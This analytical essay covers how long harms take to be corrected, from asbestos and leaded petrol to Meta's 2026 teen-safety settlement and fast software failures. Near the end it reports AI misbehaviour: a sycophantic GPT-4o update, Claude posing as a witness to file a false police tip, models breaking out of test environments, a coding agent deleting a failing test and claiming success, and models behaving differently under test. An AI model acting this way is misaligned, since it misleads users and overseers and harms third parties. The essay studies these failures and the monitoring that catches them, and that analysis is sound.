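The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented a loss that large, the campaign was worthwhile at any probability of a pandemic above about 6%, ignoring inflation. If it would have prevented only half that loss, the threshold was about 12%. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew. It is equally unfair to use later knowledge to judge officials who acted needlessly and managers who waited.

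The precautionary principle holds that lack of proof is not a good reason to delay action against a serious threat. Peterson argued in 2006 that it is incoherent as a decision rule, and rejected it as a guide to decisions in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (2007). Boyer-Kassem replies in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017) that Peterson has not proved it incoherent.

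The practical objections seem stronger. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, people who err on the side of caution assume that removing a suspected hazard creates no significant new risk and diverts little money from other uses. Nitrites in bacon can form carcinogens, but they also prevent botulism. American regulators therefore cut the permitted amount in 1978 and required an additive that blocks the carcinogens from forming.

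Defenders of precaution answer that delay also has costs, which are easier to overlook because they come later and fall on more people. The European Environment Agency's *Costs, justice and innovation* estimates that leaded petrol's damage to children's intelligence cost European countries 4–6% of their national income each year in the 1970s. That figure depends heavily on the discount rate, which converts future losses into present money. €1 of earnings lost in 40 years counts as 57 cents today at the 1.4% rate used in the estimate, but only two cents at the 10% rate that American economists used in the 1980s.

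No general rule about precaution can settle how early to act, because the answer depends on what would have to be given up in each case. Refiners in the 1920s could have used alcohol blends at a somewhat higher price, so even a modest probability of harm would have justified doing without lead. Giving up asbestos required stronger evidence, because it had many uses and fewer good substitutes. The response lags of 62 and 91 years are counted from the first reasonable grounds for concern, so they include years in which a careful official might have waited for better evidence.

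### What survives, and a better study

The finding that correction can take decades holds despite these biases. One well-dated case is enough to establish it, and how historians chose that case can't have lengthened the delay. Hindsight can shift the starting date, but asbestos use still took 34 years to collapse after Richard Doll's 1955 study.

The typical lag before correction is unknown. Estimates are biased upward because the record favors famous cases, and downward because the full lag can't be measured for harms that haven't yet been corrected. Either bias could change the estimate by a factor of two.

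Rankings of the channels are less reliable still, because a channel can affect which cases enter the record. Legal discovery produces the documents that make it look important. Disasters become famous whether or not reform follows. Regulators' successes often go unrecorded because they leave no victims. Frances Kelsey is remembered for keeping thalidomide off the American market largely because the drug harmed children in countries that allowed it.

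A better study would start with warnings issued before anyone knew whether they were right. One possible source is the hazard notices that American companies have had to send the Environmental Protection Agency since the 1970s. Researchers could draw 300 at random from the first two decades and follow each one to the present. The sample would include quick corrections and false alarms as often as they occur, and harms not yet corrected would be treated as censored.

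If 75 of the 300 warnings proved right and 60 of those 75 harms had ended, the estimated average lag would have a margin of error of about 25%, assuming a constant yearly chance of correction. For an estimate of ten years, the range would be roughly eight to thirteen years.

Companies choose what to report, so the sample would also need warnings from outside, such as case reports in medical journals and workers' complaints to inspectors. To establish when companies knew of a harm, the researchers would need legal access to some of the companies' files, and the people reading those files should not know which substances had proved harmful. To compare the channels of correction, the researchers would have to record when each one began to act in every case, including cases where it achieved nothing. They should also include countries where one channel was missing, such as New Zealand in the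 case of leaded petrol.

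## Engagement-ranking algorithms: the Meta case

On 26 August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay 47 American states at least $12 billion and to restrict teenagers' use of both apps. The states had accused it of designing the apps to be addictive and of misleading the public about the risks. This is the best-documented case in which people blame an automated optimizer for harm. It is too early to judge the case with hindsight, because researchers still disagree about whether, and how much, social media harms teenagers.

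### How a feed chooses the next post

When a user opens Instagram, software collects posts that it could show her and predicts how she would respond to each. In 2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, listed the main predictions for its feed: how likely she is to spend a few seconds on the post, like it, comment on it, save it or tap on the profile photo. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest scores first:

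```
score = weight of a like × chance of a like
      + weight of a comment × chance of a comment
      + ...
```

Employees set the weights. In 2018 Facebook gave a like one point and a substantial comment 30, according to documents that the *Wall Street Journal* later published. Suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, while a post that starts arguments has chances of 5% and 4%:

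```
photo:    0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.50
argument: 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × 30 = 1.25
```

The algorithm ranks the argument above the photo, even though the user is four times as likely to like the photo. This could happen without anyone at Facebook wanting more arguments.

Training makes the predictions more accurate, but engagement is maximized when the software sorts posts by score, and again when employees decide which changes to keep. They test a change on a random group of users and compare that group with everyone else on measures such as time spent in the app. They often keep a change that raises those measures, even if no one knows why it worked. Gizmodo gives the example of a self-conscious child who lingers on videos about dieting and so gets many more. Her feelings afterwards don't affect the score unless someone adds a term for them. Facebook added something similar in 2019, when it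 began using surveys about which posts people found worth their time.

All this happens quickly. Facebook engineers reported in 2014 that retraining their ad-click models daily instead of weekly cut prediction error by about 1%. In 2022, engineers at ByteDance, which developed TikTok, described a system that could learn from new behaviour within minutes. Eytan Bakshy, a Facebook researcher, wrote in 2014 that the company ran over a thousand experiments a day.

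### The internal studies

Facebook researchers wrote on a slide in 2019, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The *Wall Street Journal* published the line in September 2021, in a series based on documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager, had copied before she left the company. According to another slide, 13% of teenagers in Britain who had had suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram, as did 6% of those in the United States.

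Facebook replied that the "one in three" figure covered only girls who already had body image problems. For each of eleven other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with it said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. About 1% of everyone surveyed had suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram.

These corrections are fair, but 1% of ten million teenagers would still be 100,000 people. The bigger weakness is that the surveys asked teenagers what had caused their feelings, which they may not know.

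Facebook also ran an experiment, which found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, according to a court filing by school districts that became public in November 2025. The school districts say the company then shut the project down to bury the result. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. Meta's objection has some force, because people who give up an app for a study know they have done so and may expect to feel better, but that would have been a reason to run a better experiment.

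In a 2021 survey, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous week. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned as a consultant, sent findings like this to Meta's executives and later testified about them to the Senate.

### Does social media harm teenagers?

Surveys from outside Meta mostly find a small association between social media use and well-being. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Critics replied that the study combined all kinds of screen use, and that the association was stronger for girls who used social media heavily. The US Surgeon General warned in 2023 that adolescents who spent over three hours a day on social media had twice the risk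 of poor mental health, but this may be because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. Scientific American also mentions evidence that moderate users score higher on well-being than non-users.

The best causal evidence comes from Facebook's early years. The company opened its site to American colleges one group at a time from 2004, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare colleges that had access with colleges still waiting for it. They found that access worsened students' mental health by about a fifth as much as losing a job does. These students were young adults, though. Engagement ranking probably did not cause the harm, because Facebook did not introduce its news feed until September 2006, after the colleges in the study had gained access.

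Evidence on ranking itself is thinner. In late 2020, academics working with Meta gave some adult users a chronological feed for three months, and those users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. Ranking therefore increases use. The study was about politics, so it does not settle whether the extra time is harmful.

The National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population. That seems right, but an average can hide serious harm to a vulnerable minority. Meta goes further than the evidence supports when it says that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" (quoted in ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

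### Dating the case

Meta knew about the harm to body image by the time of the 2019 slide at the latest. In 2017, Britain's Royal Society for Public Health had already published a survey of 1,479 people aged 14 to 24, who rated Instagram the worst of five platforms for their mental health, partly because of its effect on body image. By the low threshold for evidence used in the other cases, the concealment lag is therefore minus two years. If that survey is considered too weak and public evidence is dated from the *Journal*'s articles instead, the lag is plus two years.

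Compulsive use, the main subject of the states' lawsuits, was public earlier still. Norwegian researchers published a scale for measuring Facebook addiction in 2012.

If the settlement proves effective, the harm to body image will have taken about seven years to correct. Otherwise, it has yet to be corrected.

### From the leak to the trial

In May 2021, before the leak, 44 attorneys general urged Facebook to drop its plan for a children's version of Instagram, according to the Minnesota Attorney General (2026). Facebook paused the project that September, two weeks after the *Journal*'s article on teenage girls. In 2024 Meta moved teenagers into accounts with stricter default settings. Meta could have reversed either decision on its own, so neither counts as a remedy.

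Nearly every state joined an investigation of Meta that began in 2021, and on 24 October 2023 a large group of them sued the company in federal court. Because Section 230, a 1996 law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post, the states focused on the apps' design and Meta's public statements about safety. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed some claims in 2024 but let much of the consumer-protection case go ahead, as her order on FindLaw shows. The states then obtained Meta's own research and messages through discovery, and their claims relied heavily on this material, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

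Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. One in New Mexico found that Meta's platforms harmed children and set a penalty of $375 million. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child. It awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta appealed the Los Angeles case in July and has said it will appeal the New Mexico case too.

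The states' trial opened in Oakland on 18 August, with Béjar as the first witness. A week later the states showed an Instagram design director a 2023 slide that read "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine", as Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026) reports. He said he did not remember writing it. Meta settled the next morning without admitting wrongdoing.

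The two sides had been negotiating for more than two years, according to their joint motion, published by the Oregon Department of Justice (2026). They agreed in the second week of trial, which suggests that the trial forced the terms, or at least the timing. By settling, Meta also avoided the release of more internal documents and testimony from Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, according to Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026).

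### What Meta agreed to

The main terms apply to users under 18 in the participating states and territories, mostly for ten years. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describes them:

| Feature | New rule | Exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across both apps | A parent can lift it; direct messages are exempt |
| Night | Blocked by default from midnight to 6 a.m. | Direct messages are exempt |
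| Notifications | Muted by default from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. | Direct messages and safety alerts still arrive |
| Feed | Option without personalised ranking | The ranked feed remains unless the teenager or a parent changes it |
| Autoplay | Option to turn it off | Stays on otherwise |
| Likes | Counts hidden by default | |

Meta must also get better at detecting users who lie about their age. It has a year to reach set levels of accuracy in telling apart children under 13, teenagers and adults.

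About $12 billion of the maximum $17.1 billion is guaranteed. (Meta's own total of about $18 billion seems to include a separate $1 billion deal with Texas.) The states will get the other $5 billion only if TikTok and YouTube accept similar restrictions and make matching payments. Meta would then also lengthen its night block and shorten the daily limit. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying officials to impose rules on its competitors. The 1998 tobacco settlement came fairly close, because it could cut payments to a state that did not make companies outside the deal put money in escrow.

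The full amount is about three months' profit for Meta. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, estimates that, spread over ten years, it comes to roughly ten days' profit a year.

An outside auditor approved by both Meta and a committee of states can examine Meta's internal documents and raw data. Meta must produce a plan to fix any serious weakness the auditor finds, but it may ignore other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential (*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). The audits run for five years, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, so Meta may face no outside audit for the second half of the ten years. Meta will also share data with an independent research foundation, if the users consent.

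### Too much or too little

Free-speech advocates object that the states used a settlement to get terms that the First Amendment might have stopped them from imposing by law. Keller calls such settlements an apparent "work-around" and points out that the users they affect, including children, had no chance to challenge them. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that the age checks will require Meta to collect more data on everyone. She also fears that limits on sexual content for minors could lead to censorship of material on LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health.

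This objection is strongest against the content limits, because rules about what teenagers may read clearly regulate speech. It is weaker against muting notifications during school hours, which Ruane herself considers reasonable on its own.

Other critics think the settlement does not address the main problem. It does not require Meta to remove infinite scroll, one of the features at issue in the Los Angeles verdict. Béjar says in *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026) that two hours of harmful recommendations are still harmful, and that the deal lets Meta define harm. New Mexico's attorney general told Fortune (2026) that his state had won stronger protections in court, including a ban on romantic or sexualized AI chatbot conversations with minors.

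The settlement largely leaves the ranking formula to Meta. Teenagers who want an unranked feed have to choose it, and few people change a default setting. If ranking is what harms teenagers, the settlement mostly limits their exposure to it. That could still help those whose main problem is lost sleep.

### Thousands of versions later

About 2,600 days passed between mid-2019 and the settlement. Meta does not publish a count of its ranking changes, but a rough estimate is possible. If it retrained its models once a day, it replaced them about 2,600 times. If it kept running a thousand experiments a day, and one in a thousand led to a lasting change in ranking, that adds another 2,600 changes. Many of these changes must have been trivial.

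Asbestos was the same mineral in 1989 as in 1898, so old evidence about it still applied. But the 2019 slide predates Reels, Instagram's feed of short videos, launched in 2020. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that better recommendations had increased time spent on Facebook by 5% in one quarter. In the same remarks, Meta (2025) predicted that its recommendation systems would become more valuable as people post more AI-made content, which no 2019 study of teenagers could have covered.

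Being able to change a product quickly can also make harm easier to correct. In September 2020 Facebook cut the weight of the angry-face reaction to zero, after its researchers had found that posts attracting it were more likely to contain misinformation. Facebook took three years to decide on this change, but making it only required changing a number, whereas removing lead from petrol required new refining equipment and years of work.

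### Too early to know

Earlier trials of similar measures showed little effect. When Instagram tested hiding like counts, its researchers saw no change in overall well-being, according to a 2020 slide that the *Journal* published. TikTok gave teenagers a 60-minute limit that they could bypass with a passcode, and internal documents from a Kentucky lawsuit show that average use fell from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. Meta's limit should do more, because only a parent can lift it. But teenagers may move to other apps, as Meta argues, in which case their total use might hardly change.

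About a month after Meta's deal, TikTok settled with Alabama alone for $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other states join. Keller considers TikTok's product commitments weak compared with Meta's. Her comparison, dated 11 November 2026, includes no settlement with YouTube, so the condition for Meta's extra $5 billion and stricter limits was still far from met.

The deadlines in Meta's settlement run from 27 August 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The age checks therefore do not have to meet their accuracy targets until August 2027. As of early December 2026, no audit results were public, and no study had measured the effect of the new limits on teenagers' health. Individuals and school districts are still pursuing claims in court, and their lawyers can continue to seek documents. The public may eventually learn from those documents whether Meta complied.

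## When harm grows faster than correction

The damage from a late correction depends on how fast the harm builds up as well as how long it lasts. Asbestos and lead harmed people over decades. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of faulty trading software.

### The arithmetic of delay

If a product does harm at a constant rate *h*, a lag of *T* years costs:

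```
total harm = h × T
```

If the harm starts at the rate *h* and grows continuously at a rate *g*, the lag costs:

```
total harm = (h / g) × (e^(gT) - 1)
```

For a harm that doubles every year, *g* is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.693. Suppose that one harm runs for 30 years at a constant one unit a year, while another starts at one unit a year and doubles annually for five years:

```
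constant: 1 × 30 = 30
doubling: (2^5 - 1) / 0.693 ≈ 45
```

The doubling harm does 50% more damage than the constant harm in a sixth of the time. About 23 of its 45 units come in the fifth year, so ending it a year earlier would prevent half the damage. Ending the constant harm a year earlier would prevent about 3%. If the doubling were monthly instead of yearly, the growing harm would reach the constant harm's total of 30 units in eight months.

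Output of some industrial products also grew exponentially. World output of vinyl chloride doubled every 2.7 years on average between 1933 and 1971. But no harm can double forever, because a product eventually runs out of new customers. The exponential formula also fits most software badly, because an update can reach every user within a day or two, after which the harm continues at a fairly steady rate. The simpler formula, *h* × *T*, works better in that case, with a very large *h*.

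Both formulas stop counting at the remedy, although some harm continues after it. PFOA takes about three years to halve in a person's blood. After the last contaminated drink, the exposure still to come is equivalent to:

```
half-life / ln 2 = 3 / 0.693 ≈ 4.3 years at that day's level
```

Nobody can restore a life or the IQ points that lead cost a child, whereas an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade.

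As harm grows, the minimum probability of danger that justifies acting also falls. If the loss from waiting another year doubles annually, while the cost of acting now rather than next year stays the same, that probability halves every year.

### Correcting too hard, too late

It seems natural to make up for a late correction with a stronger one. Control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots, shows how this can go wrong. In the simplest model, *x* is the gap between how things are and how they should be, and the correction depends on what the gap was some time ago:

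```
x'(t) = -k × x(t - d)
```

Here *x'* is the speed at which the gap changes, *k* is the strength of the correction and *d* is the delay. Without a delay, the gap shrinks smoothly however strong the correction is. With one, the outcome depends on *k* multiplied by *d*:

| k × d | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.37 (1/e) | It closes without overshooting |
| Between 0.37 and 1.57 (π/2) | It overshoots, but the swings die out |
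| Above 1.57 | It swings back and forth, further each time |

At the limit, *kd* = π/2, the swings neither shrink nor grow. A steady swing satisfies the equation only if the correction arrives exactly a quarter of a cycle late, which happens at this value.

Suppose a regulator's data are always two years old, and it changes its rules at a yearly rate equal to the gap it sees. Then *k* is 1, *d* is 2 and *kd* is 2. The rules start 100 points too lax. After one year they are exactly right, but the regulator still sees them as 100 points too lax, so it keeps tightening. By the end of the third year they are 150 points too strict. The regulator then loosens them for too long, and before the end of the seventh year they are about 208 points too lax, roughly twice the original gap. If *k* were 0.18 with the same delay, the rules would never become too strict, and about two-thirds of the gap would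 close within four years.

This is a reason for regulators to get newer information before strengthening their response. Halving the delay doubles the strength that is safe. A regulator that can't get newer data should change its rules in small steps and wait to see the effect of each one.

The analogy has limits. A regulator knows its data are old and can allow for that, and companies often change their behaviour before a rule takes effect. A permanent ban does not swing back and forth, because it does not respond to new data. Most of the corrections to asbestos, lead and tobacco were also far too weak to risk instability. The result matters more when software reacts to other software within seconds.

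### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University in Britain argued that a technology is easy to control when it is new, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol fits the second half of this dilemma. By the time Clair Patterson reported the extent of lead pollution in 1965, oil and car companies had been building refineries and engines around leaded fuel for decades. It fits the first half less well, because Yandell Henderson had warned of the danger in the 1920s, when other anti-knock fuels were already on sale. General Motors could also have learned much more by testing the additive properly before selling it.

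The dilemma is real, but the companies that would have to change make it look worse than it is. They have an interest in exaggerating both how little is known about a harm and how much it would cost to correct. The lead industry said in 1925 that nobody had proved harm, and the plastics industry's highest forecast of the cost of controlling vinyl chloride was over 300 times a later estimate.

Collingridge's own advice was to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. Software should do well by that standard.

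### Four fast failures

Four failures of automated systems have fairly precise dates. They are too few and too well known to give a typical lag before correction, but they show what took up the time.

| Failure | Time until it stopped or came to light | What ended it | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, May 2010 | 13 minutes in futures, about half an hour in all | An automatic pause, then returning buyers | Mostly temporary falls in price |
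| Knight Capital, August 2012 | 45 minutes | Staff | More than $460 million |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 5 days | Staff | Nobody has measured it |
| False police tip, July 2026 | 72 days | A search of old logs | Very little |

On 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash, an American fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of that size had taken the same firm more than five hours.

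The program's rule created a feedback loop. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the trading volume and made the program sell faster. If each contract it sold led to *m* contracts of trading in the next minute, its sales would multiply by 0.09*m* every minute, growing whenever *m* was above about 11.

The Dow Jones index fell by about 9% and recovered most of that within half an hour. Chilton (2010), then a commissioner at the US futures regulator, found no single culprit in his statement *Crash Cart*. Traders were already nervous, and they carried the disruption from futures into other markets within minutes. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London whose fake orders had added to the pressure on prices.

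The fall in futures ended after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. The stock exchanges had no common pause for individual shares, and some shares kept falling, a few to one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

An automatic stop halts a system as soon as some measurement passes a limit, without waiting for anyone to decide. It can be drastic because it acts so quickly. Human institutions took much longer to respond to the crash. *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010) dates the regulators' preliminary report to twelve days afterwards and their joint report to 1 October. On 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved new circuit breakers, which stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes.

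A badly designed stop can make things worse. In January 2016 China began halting its stock market for 15 minutes after a 5% move and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. Investors rushed to sell before the next halt, the market closed early on two of the first four days, and the government suspended the rule.

In late July 2012 Knight Capital installed new code on its order-routing servers but missed one. That server still held an old function that nobody was meant to use, and the update switched it on. The function could not detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. The SEC (2013) found that in 45 minutes on 1 August the router sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) that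 the loss took the company to the edge of bankruptcy.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, so staff generally did not read them when they arrived, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. If nobody understood the emails, they don't count as Knight's first internal knowledge of the error.

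Among the missing safeguards, the SEC listed a check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Suppose that such a check had stopped the router once it had sent 100 orders for every customer order. At the average rate, it would have reached that limit in:

```
(212 × 100) / (4,000,000 / 2,700 seconds) ≈ 14 seconds
```

If the losses built up evenly, Knight would have lost about $2.4 million.

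The engineers' first attempted repair made the problem worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which switched on the old function there too. They had acted quickly and forcefully but had misjudged the cause, so a shorter delay would not have prevented the mistake.

**The sycophantic update.** OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce this behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

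Five days is extremely fast compared with tobacco or lead, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If the update seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, it harmed 5,000 people, though nobody knows the real number. OpenAI could also have reversed the correction on its own, so strictly it was not an effective remedy.

**The police tip.** On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page asked for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model posed as a witness, wrote in the page's form that it remembered seeing someone matching the description nearby, and submitted the form. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

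Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It therefore took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. The police called the delay unacceptable. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic ended the test on the day it found the tip, so almost all of the time passed before Anthropic noticed the problem.

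Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the practical effect of this and similar incidents as minimal, which is a fair description of the outcome. But the tip did no damage because it landed in the police department's spam folder, which Anthropic could not have counted on. Judged as a near miss, the incident is good evidence of a fault in the test.

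### Why software is easier to correct than asbestos

Doctors had to reconstruct asbestos exposure from union rolls and decades-old memories. But software can record everything it does, so an investigator can look up what happened instead of estimating it from death rates. For example, the words Claude typed into the police form were in Anthropic's files from the first night.

A company that runs its software on its own servers can also replace it for everyone at once. OpenAI did so in about a day, whereas asbestos stays in a building until somebody finds and removes it. Finally, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results within hours. Researchers can't compare the same worker's health with and without a mask, and the harm from asbestos can take thirty years to appear.

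Each of these advantages has a weak point. Logs help only if somebody searches them for the right thing. A review of roughly 141,000 transcripts of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Someone reading 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of the three. SecurityWeek reports that the search missed a separate batch of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. The company found the batch in August while gathering material for an outside investigator.

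Restoring an old version does not undo what the new one has done. It can't retract a form or an email, or cancel a trade that the other side wants to keep. When Knight asked for its trades to be cancelled, the exchange cancelled those in only six stocks. A developer also can't recall a model that other people have downloaded.

People can also become dependent on software much faster than refineries came to depend on lead. In August 2025, 15 months after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced it with a newer model. So many users protested that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Collingridge's second problem can therefore arise even when changing the software takes only a few hours.

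Re-testing works only for faults that the test can detect. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (an eval is a test of a model's behaviour). Models may also behave differently when tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use and found that all six did better in real use.

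The tests measured something other than ordinary behaviour, so that result is less reassuring than it sounds. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference to their scores. Scores rose when the models were told what the test was for, and fell when they were given a false purpose. A model that guesses the purpose correctly could therefore look safer in a test than it is.

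Automatic stops can reduce reliance on searching logs afterwards. After the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic added a program that monitors its models during tests for attempts to escape the test environment. If it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic also cut off web access in all its internal tests, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Cutting off access is cruder and makes the tests less like real use, but it does not depend on recognising a dangerous action.

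### Failures that look like success

Knight's failure lowered a number that its staff were watching, the firm's own money, so they started looking for the fault within minutes. Other failures raise the number that people watch. The operators then see an improvement, and they may strengthen whatever is causing the harm. In the control equation, this changes the sign of the correction:

```
x'(t) = +k × x(t - d)
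```

When a failure isn't visible, the gap grows however strong the correction is, and it grows faster when the delay is shorter. Better data and quicker updates make this kind of failure worse, although they help with a visible one.

The GPT-4o update partly fits this description. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The new version generally did well in automated tests, and a small group of users liked it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it trusted the favourable results over the expert testers. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add a sycophancy test.

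AI agents can also produce misleading evidence of success. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In about 2% of them, the agent severely misrepresented how well it had done. In one example, an agent removed a failing test and then reported that it had converted the tests successfully. A manager who counted completed tasks would have recorded that session as a success. Engagement ranking creates a similar problem when a company counts extra time in the app as an improvement, regardless of how users feel afterwards.

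The remedy is to track a measure that the system is not trained to raise and can't easily alter, such as users' considered opinions a month later or the quality of a sample of work that people check by hand. These measurements are slow and expensive, so a company that relies on them gives up some of software's speed. The company also has to keep them out of training, because a model trained to raise them may learn to do so without becoming better.

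The April update made the model so flattering that people noticed over a weekend. If a model instead became slightly more flattering with each of fifty updates, users might never see a change large enough to complain about, and restoring the previous version would remove only a fiftieth of the problem.

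## Whether the same channels can correct AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic themselves fixed the software failures described above. Outside pressure matters more when a developer misses a harm or profits from it. Several channels that corrected older industries already reach AI developers, some within weeks. But most of them depend on information the developers choose to hand over.

### Courts

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, four months after he killed himself. Their complaint quotes months of his conversations with ChatGPT and alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

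Smokers' lawyers spent decades trying to get useful documents, while Adam's parents found his chat logs on his phone. A log records exactly what a chatbot wrote to one person on one night, but causation is still hard to prove because no one can tell from the log what he would have done otherwise. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the parents sued. That was very fast, but the controls don't count as an effective remedy because the company could withdraw them.

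The companies' internal documents are harder to get. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Google and the chatbot maker Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could make their documents public.

On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits went much further, asking a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. According to Claims Journal, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Those laws let a judge stop a practice, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of it. A nonprofit can sometimes meet this test by showing it spent staff time responding to the practice. An order halting a whole industry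 seems unlikely, but if the case survives the early motions, the plaintiffs could demand documents on what executives believed before any disaster had happened.

In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, points to tobacco, asbestos, leaded petrol and PFAS to argue that shareholders often make back all their money and more from companies that never pay for the damage they do. He leans towards making companies strictly liable at first for harm their AI causes, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Not understanding the AI would be no defence. Later, courts might excuse a company that could prove its system was safe and more reliable than human judgement. Liability would pass up through subsidiaries until it reached a company able to pay, and if none could, it would fall on the investors.

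Passing liability upwards would block manoeuvres like the one Johnson & Johnson tried with its talc lawsuits. Strict liability would make finding memos that show what a company knew less important. But plaintiffs would still have to prove causation, and no company can pay for a large enough catastrophe. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market, so if it caused a $10 trillion loss, more than 80% would go unpaid. Making investors cover the rest would end limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they put in, and few legislatures would do that.

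### Outside evaluators

Clair Patterson could measure lead in the air without Ethyl's permission. Anyone can likewise test a released chatbot, but outsiders can't examine unreleased models, or how a company trains and monitors them, unless the company grants access.

The evaluator with the most access so far is METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research (METR 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

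Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but requested no redactions.

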